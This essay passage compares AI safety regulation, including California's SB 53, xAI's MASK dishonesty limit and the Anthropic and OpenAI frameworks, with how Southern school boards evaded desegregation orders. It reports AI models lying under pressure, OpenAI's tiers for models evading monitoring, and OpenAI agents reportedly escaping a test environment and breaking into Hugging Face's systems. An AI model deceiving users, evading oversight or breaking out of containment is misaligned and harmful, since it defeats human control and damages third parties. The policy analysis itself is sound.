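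Opponents of state AI laws in the United States have tried to override them with federal power, which lawyers call pre-emption. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the growing number of state AI bills. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

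The House bill would have suspended state AI laws for ten years, a very long delay unless Congress passed a federal safety law in the meantime. The executive order is weaker because a president can't repeal a state law, so developers must keep obeying SB 53 unless Congress or a court overrides it. Supporters of pre-emption make a serious argument that fifty different sets of rules would be costly and confusing. But that argument supports a single national standard, which the House bill didn't include.

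### Late safety documents

A company that lobbies for a later deadline and gets one has not broken any rule. Legislators voted for the change in public, and voters can hold them responsible. The new date may be a bad idea, but the legislators who decide the law's purpose have approved the delay. A company that misses a deadline already in force delays without their approval.

Before the current laws applied, developers were sometimes late with safety documents. OpenAI released deep research, an AI agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025. It published the agent's safety report on 25 February, when it extended the tool to more subscribers. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card describing its testing about three weeks later. xAI missed its own deadline for a safety framework the same year.

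These companies could be criticised for breaking voluntary promises or falling short of good practice, but SB 53, which requires a transparency report at release, was not yet in force. A large developer that repeated Google's three-week gap today would risk a fine, unless it could argue that an "experimental" release did not count.

A three-week delay is much shorter than Nashville's twelve years, but it still matters because people can misuse a model from the day it comes out. If the developer lets users download the model, it can't take the copies back after publishing worrying test results. Outside researchers also lose the chance to object while the developer can still easily change its plans.

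A fixed deadline helps only if somebody enforces it. Birmingham's board ignored a 30-day limit in Alabama law and still won its case. California's Attorney General could likewise decide not to sue over a report that is three weeks late, and developers would soon learn how much lateness the state tolerates.

### How much can AI change in 16 months?

Schools changed slowly, so a judge in 1968 could still order much the same remedy as a judge in 1957, though too late for the children who had already left. A postponed AI rule may end up applying to very different systems from the ones it was written for, because AI models change so fast.

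METR measures this change with a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double about 4.4 times during the EU's 16-month postponement, taking the best models from one-hour tasks to tasks of roughly 20 hours.

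The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 130.8 days for models released since 2023 and at 196.5 days over the whole period METR had measured.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Doublings in 16 months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 4.4 | About 20-fold |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | 130.8 days | 3.7 | About 13-fold |
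| METR, January 2026, whole period | 196.5 days | 2.5 | About 6-fold |

Human completion times are also uncertain, because METR relies on a limited number of people attempting each task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed of growth is therefore better established than the length of task a model can handle.

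A 20-fold longer time horizon does not make a model 20 times as capable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A 20-fold longer horizon does not make a model 20 times as dangerous either, since the length of a software task does not determine whether it could help a criminal.

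METR's tasks also suit AI better than much real work does. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker where success requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's chart with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than projected.

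The trend may not last either. If task length doubled every 3.6 months throughout the ten-year ban on state AI laws, it would double about 33 times, turning a one-hour task into one lasting around a million years. The calculation is only useful over short periods.

The calculation also has little bearing on the rules that the EU postponed. A program that ranks job applications can discriminate without being able to do 20 hours of programming, and employers may keep using the same program throughout the delay. The calculation matters more for laws on frontier models, where each new generation may have dangerous abilities that the last one lacked. Developers will probably release several generations before Illinois's audit requirement begins in 2028.

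## How little can count as compliance?

A Southern school board that could no longer put off desegregation could admit a few Black pupils to a white school and otherwise keep its dual system, with one set of schools for white children and another for Black children. This token desegregation gave the board evidence of compliance to show a judge.

A convenient cut-off for token desegregation is fewer than 2% of a district's Black pupils attending desegregated schools. In 1960, even the typical desegregated district was below this. Based on the averages Cascio and colleagues report, an ordinary Southern district had about 2,700 Black pupils, so it could send 50 of them to white schools and stay under the cut-off. In 1956, the only desegregated district in their data was Hot Springs, Arkansas, where less than 1% of Black pupils attended school with any white pupils.

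Districts with a larger share of Black pupils were no less likely to make a token start on desegregation, but they resisted going further. Cascio and colleagues think this is consistent with white residents caring more about avoiding contact with Black pupils than about the principle of separate schools. A token plan gave up the principle but involved very little contact.

By 1966, 99% of districts had at least some racial mixing, so researchers soon needed a better measure than whether a district had any. In 1968, the average district would still have had to reassign 72% of its Black pupils to give every school the same racial mix. The number of AI companies that have published a safety framework will likewise become uninformative, now that the law requires large developers to publish one.

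### Freedom of choice in New Kent County

Until 1968, a district could fully comply with federal rules by adopting a freedom-of-choice plan, which let each pupil apply to any school. The board then had nothing more to do until a family applied.

New Kent County, in rural Virginia, had 740 Black pupils, 550 white pupils and two schools, according to a brief of the U.S. Supreme Court case about its desegregation plan. Each school taught every grade. Pupils could choose between them, and in most grades a pupil who made no choice stayed at the same school. According to the Court's 1968 opinion, no white pupil had chosen Watkins, the Black school, in three years. The formerly white school had enrolled 115 Black pupils, but 85% of the county's Black pupils were still at Watkins.

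About 15% of New Kent's Black pupils attended a mixed school, well above the 2% cut-off. But the board had left desegregation entirely to Black families, and the county still had a school that only Black children attended.

Some Black families probably stayed at Watkins because they preferred it, since their children had friends and teachers there, but families also had reasons to be afraid of leaving. The encyclopedia entry *Green v. County School Board of New Kent County* says that Black parents often feared losing their jobs, or violence and harassment, if their children moved to a white school. The US Commission on Civil Rights had gathered evidence about freedom-of-choice plans across the South, which the Supreme Court quoted in a footnote, and found that fear of retaliation deterred many Black families. In some areas, white people had attacked, threatened or financially punished families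 whose children had moved.

Cascio and colleagues note that schools also often turned down the few Black pupils who applied, on supposedly race-neutral grounds. A low number of transfers could therefore mean that pupils preferred to stay where they were, were afraid to apply or had been refused, and enrolment figures alone could not show which.

The Court ruled that a plan had to work in practice. According to DocsTeach, the county then sent grades 1 to 6 to the old Watkins building and grades 7 to 12 to the other school. The county had only two schools, so the board could have done this years earlier without needing any family to volunteer.

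### Limits and offers

Token admissions and freedom-of-choice plans worked in different ways, and AI developers could copy either.

If a rule sets a minimum and doing more is burdensome, reluctant organisations will tend to do just enough to meet it. A school board could meet the minimum exactly by admitting one Black child. A developer has less control over how its model scores on a safety test, but it can often choose which version of the test to use, what instructions the model receives, and which snapshot of the model to release.

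The second relies on a duty to offer something, which is easy to meet when nobody is able to accept. For example, a developer might invite outside researchers to test a model for two days, forbid them to publish, and then announce that no researcher had reported a problem. A confidential hotline for employees can fail in the same way. If nobody calls it, the company may have no problems, or its staff may expect managers to work out who called.

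### xAI's limit on lying

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has given the clearest example of a developer setting a numerical limit for itself. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it joined other developers in promising to be open about the risks of its models. xAI's draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025) followed in February 2025. Where the limits should have been, xAI wrote "X%", with examples in brackets. The draft covered only future models "not currently in development", so it did not apply to anything xAI was selling or building.

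Some of xAI's example limits were demanding. It suggested a limit of 15% on a test of practical virology, where expert virologists averaged 22.1% and the best AI models already scored 35.4%. But it suggested a limit of 50% for lying.

xAI said it would update the draft within three months but took six. In the meantime it released its Grok 4 model without publishing any safety tests, as Fortune (2025) reported that July. xAI's full *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated 20 August. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes its rule on lying: to deploy a system, xAI required "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

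MASK is a public set of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. It works in three steps:

1. The tester puts the model in a situation where it has an incentive to lie, and records its answer.
2. The tester asks about the same fact in a neutral setting, to find out what the model believes.
3. The tester compares the two.

The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. An answer does not count as a lie if the model's beliefs on that question are inconsistent, so a model with less consistent beliefs can score better.

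Six days after adopting the limit, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) for a model that writes software. The model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%. xAI suggested that its safety training was partly responsible, because the training had taught the model to answer every question that did not show clear intent to do something prohibited. xAI said it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns".

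That explanation is weak. xAI's rule made no exception for coding models, and xAI did not mention the limit in the model card. In the same card, xAI said it ran the usual tests because people could use the model for general chat. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that lying may matter more in a coding agent, which acts on a user's behalf, than in a chatbot. xAI broke the letter of its own rule, so this was not avoision. SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI faced no fine under it.

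xAI's next models were below the limit, but not by much. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page, lists a rate of 47% for that model. In November 2025, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gave 49% for the version that reasons before it answers and 46% for the version that doesn't. xAI wrote that honesty training had reduced the rate at which Grok 4.1 lies, though both versions did worse than Grok 4, at 43%.

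On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that lies 49% of the time is about ten lies short of the limit. If the questions are like a random sample of those the model could face, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so the test could not reliably distinguish this model from one that lies 51% of the time.

Later results are hard to compare because xAI changed the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) used a "modified version" of MASK. By July 2026 the company was also trading as SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* both used "MASK-Rectified", which does not count an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role.

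| Model | Results published | Dishonesty rate | Version of MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Original |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | Original |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% | Original |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Original |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | Modified |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | Role-play excluded |
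| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.9% | Role-play excluded |

Excluding role-play is a reasonable correction, because a model that a user has asked to play a villain isn't deceiving anyone when the villain lies. But a fall from 49% to under 1% could come mostly from better models or mostly from the new scoring. Grok 4.5's score under the old method would have shown which, but xAI did not publish it.

The three scores of 46%, 47% and 49% look suspicious together, and xAI may have aimed for a result just below the 50% limit. But xAI had just released a model that scored 71.9%, so it evidently did not feel that it had to get under the limit. The limit also predates these models, since xAI had suggested the same figure in February. Perhaps xAI needed a consumer chatbot to pass because it couldn't use the coding excuse for one, but the published results can't show that.

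### The pressure to find no danger

A developer that sets a limit on what its models can do, and judges for itself when they have reached it, can also remain compliant by interpreting unclear evidence in its own favour.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to rely on "if-then" commitments. If a model gained a certain dangerous ability, the company would put specified safeguards in place or pause. Suppose that a model helps novices with some steps in making a pathogen but not others. Deciding that it has crossed the threshold could mean months of delay, and there is no immediate downside to deciding otherwise.

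Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky also says he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure. In February 2026 the company released a third version of the policy, without the commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists this pressure among the company's justifications for the change, and adds that it could give a misleading picture of the risk. Anthropic's main justification was that if it slowed down alone, less careful competitors would take the lead.

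Karnofsky's account is useful because he was describing a weakness in a policy he had helped to write. But he was also defending the decision to weaken that policy, and the pressure was part of his argument. Outsiders can accept that the pressure existed without accepting his view of how Anthropic responded to it. To check that view, they would need the test results behind each decision.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his post about the change, Karnofsky recalls hoping that, if political will was strong, voluntary company policies would become a "floor" for regulation. SB 53 has partly fulfilled that hope by making companies' frameworks binding, but a company can reduce its legal duties by promising less in its framework.

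### How specific are the published frameworks?

According to Gallagher, who writes about the findings of a watchdog called the Midas Project, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 just before the law took effect. She describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The more detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, which the state can't enforce. Anthropic had supported SB 53, so dislike of the law doesn't explain the difference. A company's lawyers might advise promising less in any document that could lead to a fine.

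xAI at first did the opposite. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, kept the 50% limit on lying. It also required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The questions on biology and chemistry belong to an internal test, so only xAI can check that limit. Anyone with access to the model could run MASK.

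xAI's revised *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June, drops both numbers and sets no other numerical limits. The company will release a model if it finds the risks "acceptable", and its decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Two weeks later, xAI described Grok 4.5's low dishonesty rate as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". In the Grok 4.6 card, the company wrote that the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. Readers can't verify this because xAI did not publish the thresholds.

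The timing fits the incentive that SB 53 gives large developers to avoid precise promises. Another, more innocent explanation is that xAI drew on the EU's Code of Practice for the new framework, and the Code asks for a broader process than a pair of test scores. The new version does cover some things in more detail, including how xAI will estimate risks and monitor models after release.

Other developers define their limits in words. Meta bases its thresholds on how much a model would contribute to carrying out a catastrophic scenario, such as an attack with a weapon. This measure is closer than a score on a lying test to the harm that legislators fear, but Meta has to judge the size of the contribution. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out processes that let the company add better tests as they develop, and Microsoft expects to revise the framework significantly.

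The documents have also come to look alike. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and xAI's revised framework share a sequence of headings, from identifying and analysing systemic risks to deciding whether they are acceptable. METR has published a template based mainly on the EU Code, with example wording and blanks to fill in. METR warns that the template does not necessarily represent its idea of a good framework. Templates save honest companies time, but they also make it easy for a reluctant company to produce a document with every expected heading, so reviewers have to check what the company promises under each one.

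*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* does this systematically, judging twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The review appeared in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so it is more useful as a baseline than as an assessment of what companies have written since. California still has to decide how much detail to expect, which Ziosi and colleagues list among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

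A more detailed framework isn't always better. xAI's limit on lying, measured with the MASK benchmark, was among the most precise promises any developer had made, but *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a catastrophically misaligned model. A developer with a vague framework may also test its models carefully. Still, a precise promise lets outsiders see when a company breaks it, as they did with Grok Code Fast 1.

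### Telling a token effort from an honest near miss

A result just inside a limit proves little by itself, because some honest developers will get one by chance. Investigators could look for four kinds of further evidence.

If developers are aiming at a limit, their results should cluster just inside it, with few just outside. The Southern figures showed this pattern across hundreds of districts. Only four xAI models have scores on the original test, far too few to show such a pattern, and one of them scored more than 20 points over the limit.

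Grok 4.1 had higher rates of both dishonesty and sycophancy than Grok 4. The sycophancy rate, meaning how often a model abandons its own judgement to agree with a user, rose from 7% to 19% with reasoning and 23% without. Training a model to pass one test may improve that score and little else, but these two increases suggest that Grok 4.1 became less reliable in general. xAI may still have stopped working on honesty once the score was low enough.

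A score of 49% is informative if the developer tested one finished model, but it is mostly luck if the developer tested twelve snapshots and released the only one below 50%. Investigators would therefore need records of every result, the instructions the model received and any change to the scoring. The instructions matter because a model may behave differently under different ones. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with the standing instructions it gives the model in its own products. That makes sense for those products, but the results may be less informative about how the model behaves for a business customer that writes different instructions.

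**What the organisation did next.** New Kent's board could see each year that no white pupil had chosen Watkins, but kept the plan until a court intervened. A developer that cared about honesty would treat 49% as a bad result and explain how it planned to improve. If it offered outside testing and nobody took part, it would ask researchers why and change the terms.

Judgements like Anthropic's need a different check because they produce no scores that could cluster. An outside panel could review the same test results without knowing what the company decided. If the company finds less danger than the panel about as often as it finds more, it is probably making honest mistakes. If it nearly always finds less, the pressure Karnofsky described is probably affecting its decisions.

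## How do substitutes replace what was ordered?

An institution that owes people one thing can offer them another and call the two equal. Southern states did this in higher education before *Brown*, when the Supreme Court still allowed segregation if the separate facilities were equal. A state whose only public law school was for white students had no equal school for Black applicants, but it could offer them something else rather than admit them.

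### Three university cases

Lloyd Gaines applied to the University of Missouri's law school in 1935. The university turned him away because he was Black, and the state offered to pay his tuition at a law school in a neighbouring state. Missouri said this arrangement was temporary and would end when Lincoln University, the state's Black university, opened a law school. Lincoln's board could open one whenever it thought this necessary and practicable.

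In *Missouri ex rel. Gaines v. Canada* (1938), the two sides argued about whether a law school in Kansas or Illinois would prepare Gaines for practice in Missouri as well as a school in Missouri would. The Supreme Court called that question beside the point, because Missouri gave white residents a legal education inside the state and denied one to Black residents, and "payment of tuition fees in another State does not remove the discrimination". Missouri also said that few Black residents wanted to study law. The Court replied that the right belonged to Gaines personally, regardless of how many others wanted the same education.

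The ruling let Missouri open a separate school, which the state did in St. Louis in 1939. Gaines disappeared that March, so his lawyers could never ask the Court whether the new school was equal.

The Court answered that question in a Texas case. Heman Sweatt, a postman from Houston, applied to the University of Texas law school in 1946. A state judge agreed that Texas was violating his rights but gave the state six months to provide an equal alternative. Texas planned a school with no faculty of its own, where four University of Texas professors would teach, and Sweatt refused to enrol. By the time his case reached the Supreme Court, Texas had opened a better law school at the Texas State University for Negroes. The last two rows of this table are derived from the school sizes given in the Court's opinion in *Sweatt v. Painter* (1950).

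| | University of Texas | New school |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time professors | 16 | 5 |
| Students | 850 | 23 |
| Library volumes | More than 65,000 | About 16,500 |
| Students per full-time professor | 53 | 5 |
| Volumes per student | 76 | 717 |

Per student, the substitute had more professors and far more books. A state free to choose the measure could therefore have presented the new school as better. The Court counted professors and books and found the University of Texas superior, but it gave more weight to qualities "incapable of objective measurement", such as the faculty's reputation and the influence of former students. The new school also cut Sweatt off from white Texans, who made up 85% of the state's population and included most of the lawyers, witnesses, jurors and judges he would meet in his career.

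Texas argued that it treated the races alike because white students could not attend the new school. The justices doubted that any white student at the University of Texas would complain about being kept out. Their answer suggests that one way to spot a poor substitute is to ask whether people who have the original would swap it for the substitute.

Oklahoma's substitute was harder to spot. George McLaurin, a teacher with a master's degree, wanted a doctorate in education from the University of Oklahoma. After a federal court ruled in 1948 that he was entitled to the course, the university admitted him but kept him apart from other students. He sat in a room next to the classroom, worked at an assigned desk on the library's mezzanine and ate in the cafeteria at a different time from white students. The university later moved him into the classroom, in a row for Black students, and let him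 eat at the usual time at a separate table.

McLaurin had the same teachers and books as his classmates, so an inventory would have shown no difference. In *McLaurin v. Oklahoma State Regents* (1950), decided on the same day as *Sweatt*, the Court found that the rules seating him apart from other students still impaired his ability to discuss ideas with them and to learn his profession. Oklahoma warned that white students might avoid him even without the rules. The Court said that the students' freedom to make that choice did not allow the state to impose it.

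After these rulings, a state had to show that the substitute gave the student as much as the original would have, including benefits that nobody could measure. Under *Gaines*, the state also had to provide these benefits itself.

### Equal buildings and separate classrooms

Southern governors could see that the courts were likely to rule against segregated schools. In 1951, South Carolina introduced a 3% sales tax and authorised $75 million in bonds, largely to build better schools for Black children. Georgia and Mississippi planned similar programmes. South Carolina was facing a lawsuit over schools in Clarendon County, which had been spending $179 a year on each white pupil and $43 on each Black pupil. At the trial that May, the school board's lawyer admitted that the schools were unequal and asked for time to improve them. Two of the three judges agreed and left segregation in place.

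Equalisation was a better substitute than a tuition grant. Children moved from wooden shacks into brick schools, and some got a school bus for the first time. But states that had neglected Black schools for decades spent the money only when segregation was at risk, so the spending is weak evidence that they had come to believe in equality.

When the Clarendon case reached the Supreme Court as part of *Brown*, the justices accepted that the states had equalised buildings, curricula and teachers' pay, or were doing so. They then considered how segregation itself affected children and, citing *Sweatt* and *McLaurin*, concluded that separate schools were unequal even if everything measurable matched.

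After courts ordered Black and white pupils into the same buildings, some white parents chose private academies, and some districts separated the pupils again by classroom. A school could test every child, put high and low scorers in separate classes, and end up with one mostly white class and one mostly Black one. Such a school would count as integrated in the school-by-school enrolment figures that Cascio and colleagues used.

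Schools group pupils by ability for honest reasons too, since children at a similar level are easier to teach together. But children who had spent years in underfunded schools were likely to score lower, so grouping by test scores could recreate segregation inside a desegregated school. In 1967, a federal judge struck down the tracking system in Washington, D.C. He found that its aptitude tests were designed around white middle-class children and put poor and Black children in lower tracks that few of them ever left.

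A federal appeals court set out a more general rule in *McNeal v. Tate County School District* (1975), a Mississippi case. A district whose ability groups produced segregated classes had to show either that the groups did not reflect the effects of past segregation or that they would repair those effects by giving pupils better opportunities. The rule put the burden of proof on the district, which knew most about how it had sorted the children.

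### Anthropic's two documents

A safety document can match another on everything easy to count, such as headings and risk categories, and still lack the one promise that would stop a release. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep one document for legal purposes and another that sets out the company's own approach. Critics suspect that both companies have given the public the document that is weaker on the points that matter.

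When Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025, it kept its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which still contained the promise to pause. Anthropic said the older policy would continue to describe what the company thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law.

In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as competition intensifies. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. It did so openly and at length, but the law did not cover the decision because the promise was in the voluntary policy.

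The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing safeguards against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Protection against theft by the most capable governments is now only a recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment if it has a model that could greatly accelerate research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It makes a similar promise for the case where every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. Anthropic decides whether either condition holds, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

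The old commitment was also weaker than many people thought. GovAI points to a footnote that would have let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. The policy's first version had allowed this only in an extreme emergency, and the second broadened the exception. Readers who took the policy as an unconditional promise to pause misread it, although GovAI's researchers say Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

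In return, Anthropic promised two new kinds of document. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with its overall view of the danger from its models and its reasons for continuing. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it says are not hard commitments. GovAI's researchers disliked the new version at first but became more positive as they studied it, partly because they thought Anthropic was unlikely to keep its old promise to pause. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments and leave out the reports.

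Gallagher argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework, because the company designed the framework to be easy to pass. But this legal document covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats, which version 3.0 of the voluntary policy leaves out. By July 2026, according to Anthropic's summary of its commitments, it also covered harmful manipulation. As with the library in Texas, the comparison depends on what one counts. The compliance framework does better on the range of risks covered, but Gallagher's complaint is that it does not bind Anthropic to any particular safeguard.

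If Anthropic had used the Responsible Scaling Policy as its framework under SB 53, California could have fined it from January for breaking the promise to pause. But Anthropic could still have withdrawn the promise by publishing a revised framework and its reasons. Keeping the policy separate therefore deprived the public of about eight weeks of legal protection for that promise. The more lasting loss is that the state cannot use SB 53's framework duty to make Anthropic deliver the Risk Reports or outside reviews it now promises.

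Anthropic's case also differs from Missouri's because Missouri owed Gaines a legal education, whereas SB 53 never required Anthropic to promise a pause. Anthropic also did not present the compliance framework as equal to the voluntary policy, which it said might go further. If the compliance framework meets the Act's requirements, Anthropic has done what the law required, and the complaint is that the Act should require more.

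### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI comes closer to offering a substitute. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, three months after a dispute over whether GPT-5.3-Codex met the older Preparedness Framework. The company called the older document "the foundation" of its approach and said the new one applied the relevant parts to specific legal duties. In the new document, OpenAI identifies it as the company's framework under California's law, so the promises in that document are the ones the state can enforce.

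The Frontier Governance Framework divides systemic risk into four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It sets three tiers of capability for each category except manipulation, where OpenAI says its approach is still exploratory. For loss of control, a tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow tests that push it to do so. A tier 2 model can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring, including checks on its written reasoning. At tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that a model is escaping human control.

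In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. For GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, it had instead published assessments under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53 and that the newer framework explains how its practices align with particular regulations.

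The dispute is partly about a phrase in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI says that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", so it could argue that it need not assign one every time. But it also says that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, and that it records the results of its assessments in a model report, which it equates with the transparency report that SB 53 requires. OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately and left them out of the report, which would be a failure to disclose, or it may never have assigned them, which would be a failure to follow its own procedure unless the phrase excuses it.

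In its framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards tailored to a model's capability but does not list any for a given tier. This is a looser commitment than the one Forlini reports, which is to different safeguards at each tier. Publishing a model's tier would therefore not automatically have held the model back, though it would have given outsiders a clear judgement to challenge.

Readers lost more in some categories than in others. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, which means the model can carry out advanced attacks by itself. This level closely matches tier 3 in the legal document, so a reader could work out the missing tier. Readers had no such rating to work from for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework does not assess it, according to the Midas Project.

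OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes some relevant evidence in its section on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. The section reports results from tests that tempt the model to misbehave, and OpenAI sensibly warns that seeing no failures in them does not establish that the model is reliable. But the card does not include OpenAI's judgement of whether its monitoring could still catch the model misbehaving.

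The two frameworks also define serious harm differently. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, as SB 53 does. A risk of 200 deaths would therefore count under the law but not under the older document. OpenAI says its safeguards also address smaller harms, so the gap may matter little in practice, but an assessment under one definition does not necessarily show whether a risk meets the other.

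California has since sued OpenAI on different grounds. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The complaint, filed on 16 November, alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

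If that is right, the public had an incomplete picture of the same risk for which OpenAI published no tier. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

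Neither Xinhua nor Boone reports a claim under SB 53, so the case may not settle whether OpenAI had to give the public a risk tier. The state could still take up the question. The Attorney General's office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws.

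### Prudence or replacement?

A company can have good reasons to write a separate legal document. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as threats to human survival, while SB 53 gives the phrase a precise legal meaning. A single document would have to use the phrase in two senses or change what the voluntary policy covers. Separate documents may also keep more detail public. xAI may have dropped its numerical limits because it feared being fined for breaking precise promises. A company with that fear can still publish such promises in a voluntary document.

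Neither company seems simply opposed to regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and later argued in a policy proposal that Congress should not override state laws unless it passes a rigorous federal law. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked California to add rules to SB 53. This is some evidence of good faith, but a company gives up less by supporting a law if it expects to write its own standards under it.

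Early drafts of Anthropic's compliance framework would be better evidence. If the first draft contained the promise to pause, and the company's lawyers removed it because of the fines, the framework replaced a stronger commitment. If the drafts began from a list of what SB 53 requires, ordinary prudence is the likelier explanation. Outsiders can't see these drafts, but an Attorney General might be able to obtain them with a subpoena.

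Release decisions would also help show whether Anthropic's revised policy protects the public less than the earlier one. The earlier policy had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. According to GovAI, Anthropic had committed to explaining, once a model crossed it, how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 replaced this with a higher threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If a model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, and Anthropic made an equally thorough case for it in its Risk Reports, the public would have lost little. Without such a case, the revision would have removed a real protection.

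*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that without change logs, outsiders can't easily distinguish sensible adaptation from weakened commitments. Anthropic keeps a change log for its voluntary policy, and OpenAI promises one for its legal framework. But a log of changes to one document won't show that a developer left out a promise it made in the other, so readers have to compare the two.

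The most useful evidence about OpenAI would be dated records of its release decisions. If they show that staff assigned GPT-6 Astra a loss-of-control tier before its release, the company followed its legal framework internally but didn't tell the public the result. If the records contain only the Preparedness Framework's categories, OpenAI assessed the model under the document it preferred instead of the enforceable one.

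## How do organisations move outside a rule's coverage?

*Brown* rested on the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds states and their local governments but not private bodies. A county that ran no public schools might therefore have nothing to desegregate.

### Prince Edward County

Prince Edward County, in rural Virginia, was one of the original defendants in *Brown*. In 1959 a federal appeals court told it to start admitting pupils that September without regard to race. The county's supervisors refused to levy any school taxes, and the public schools stayed shut. A private foundation opened schools for white children and ran them on donations in their first year.

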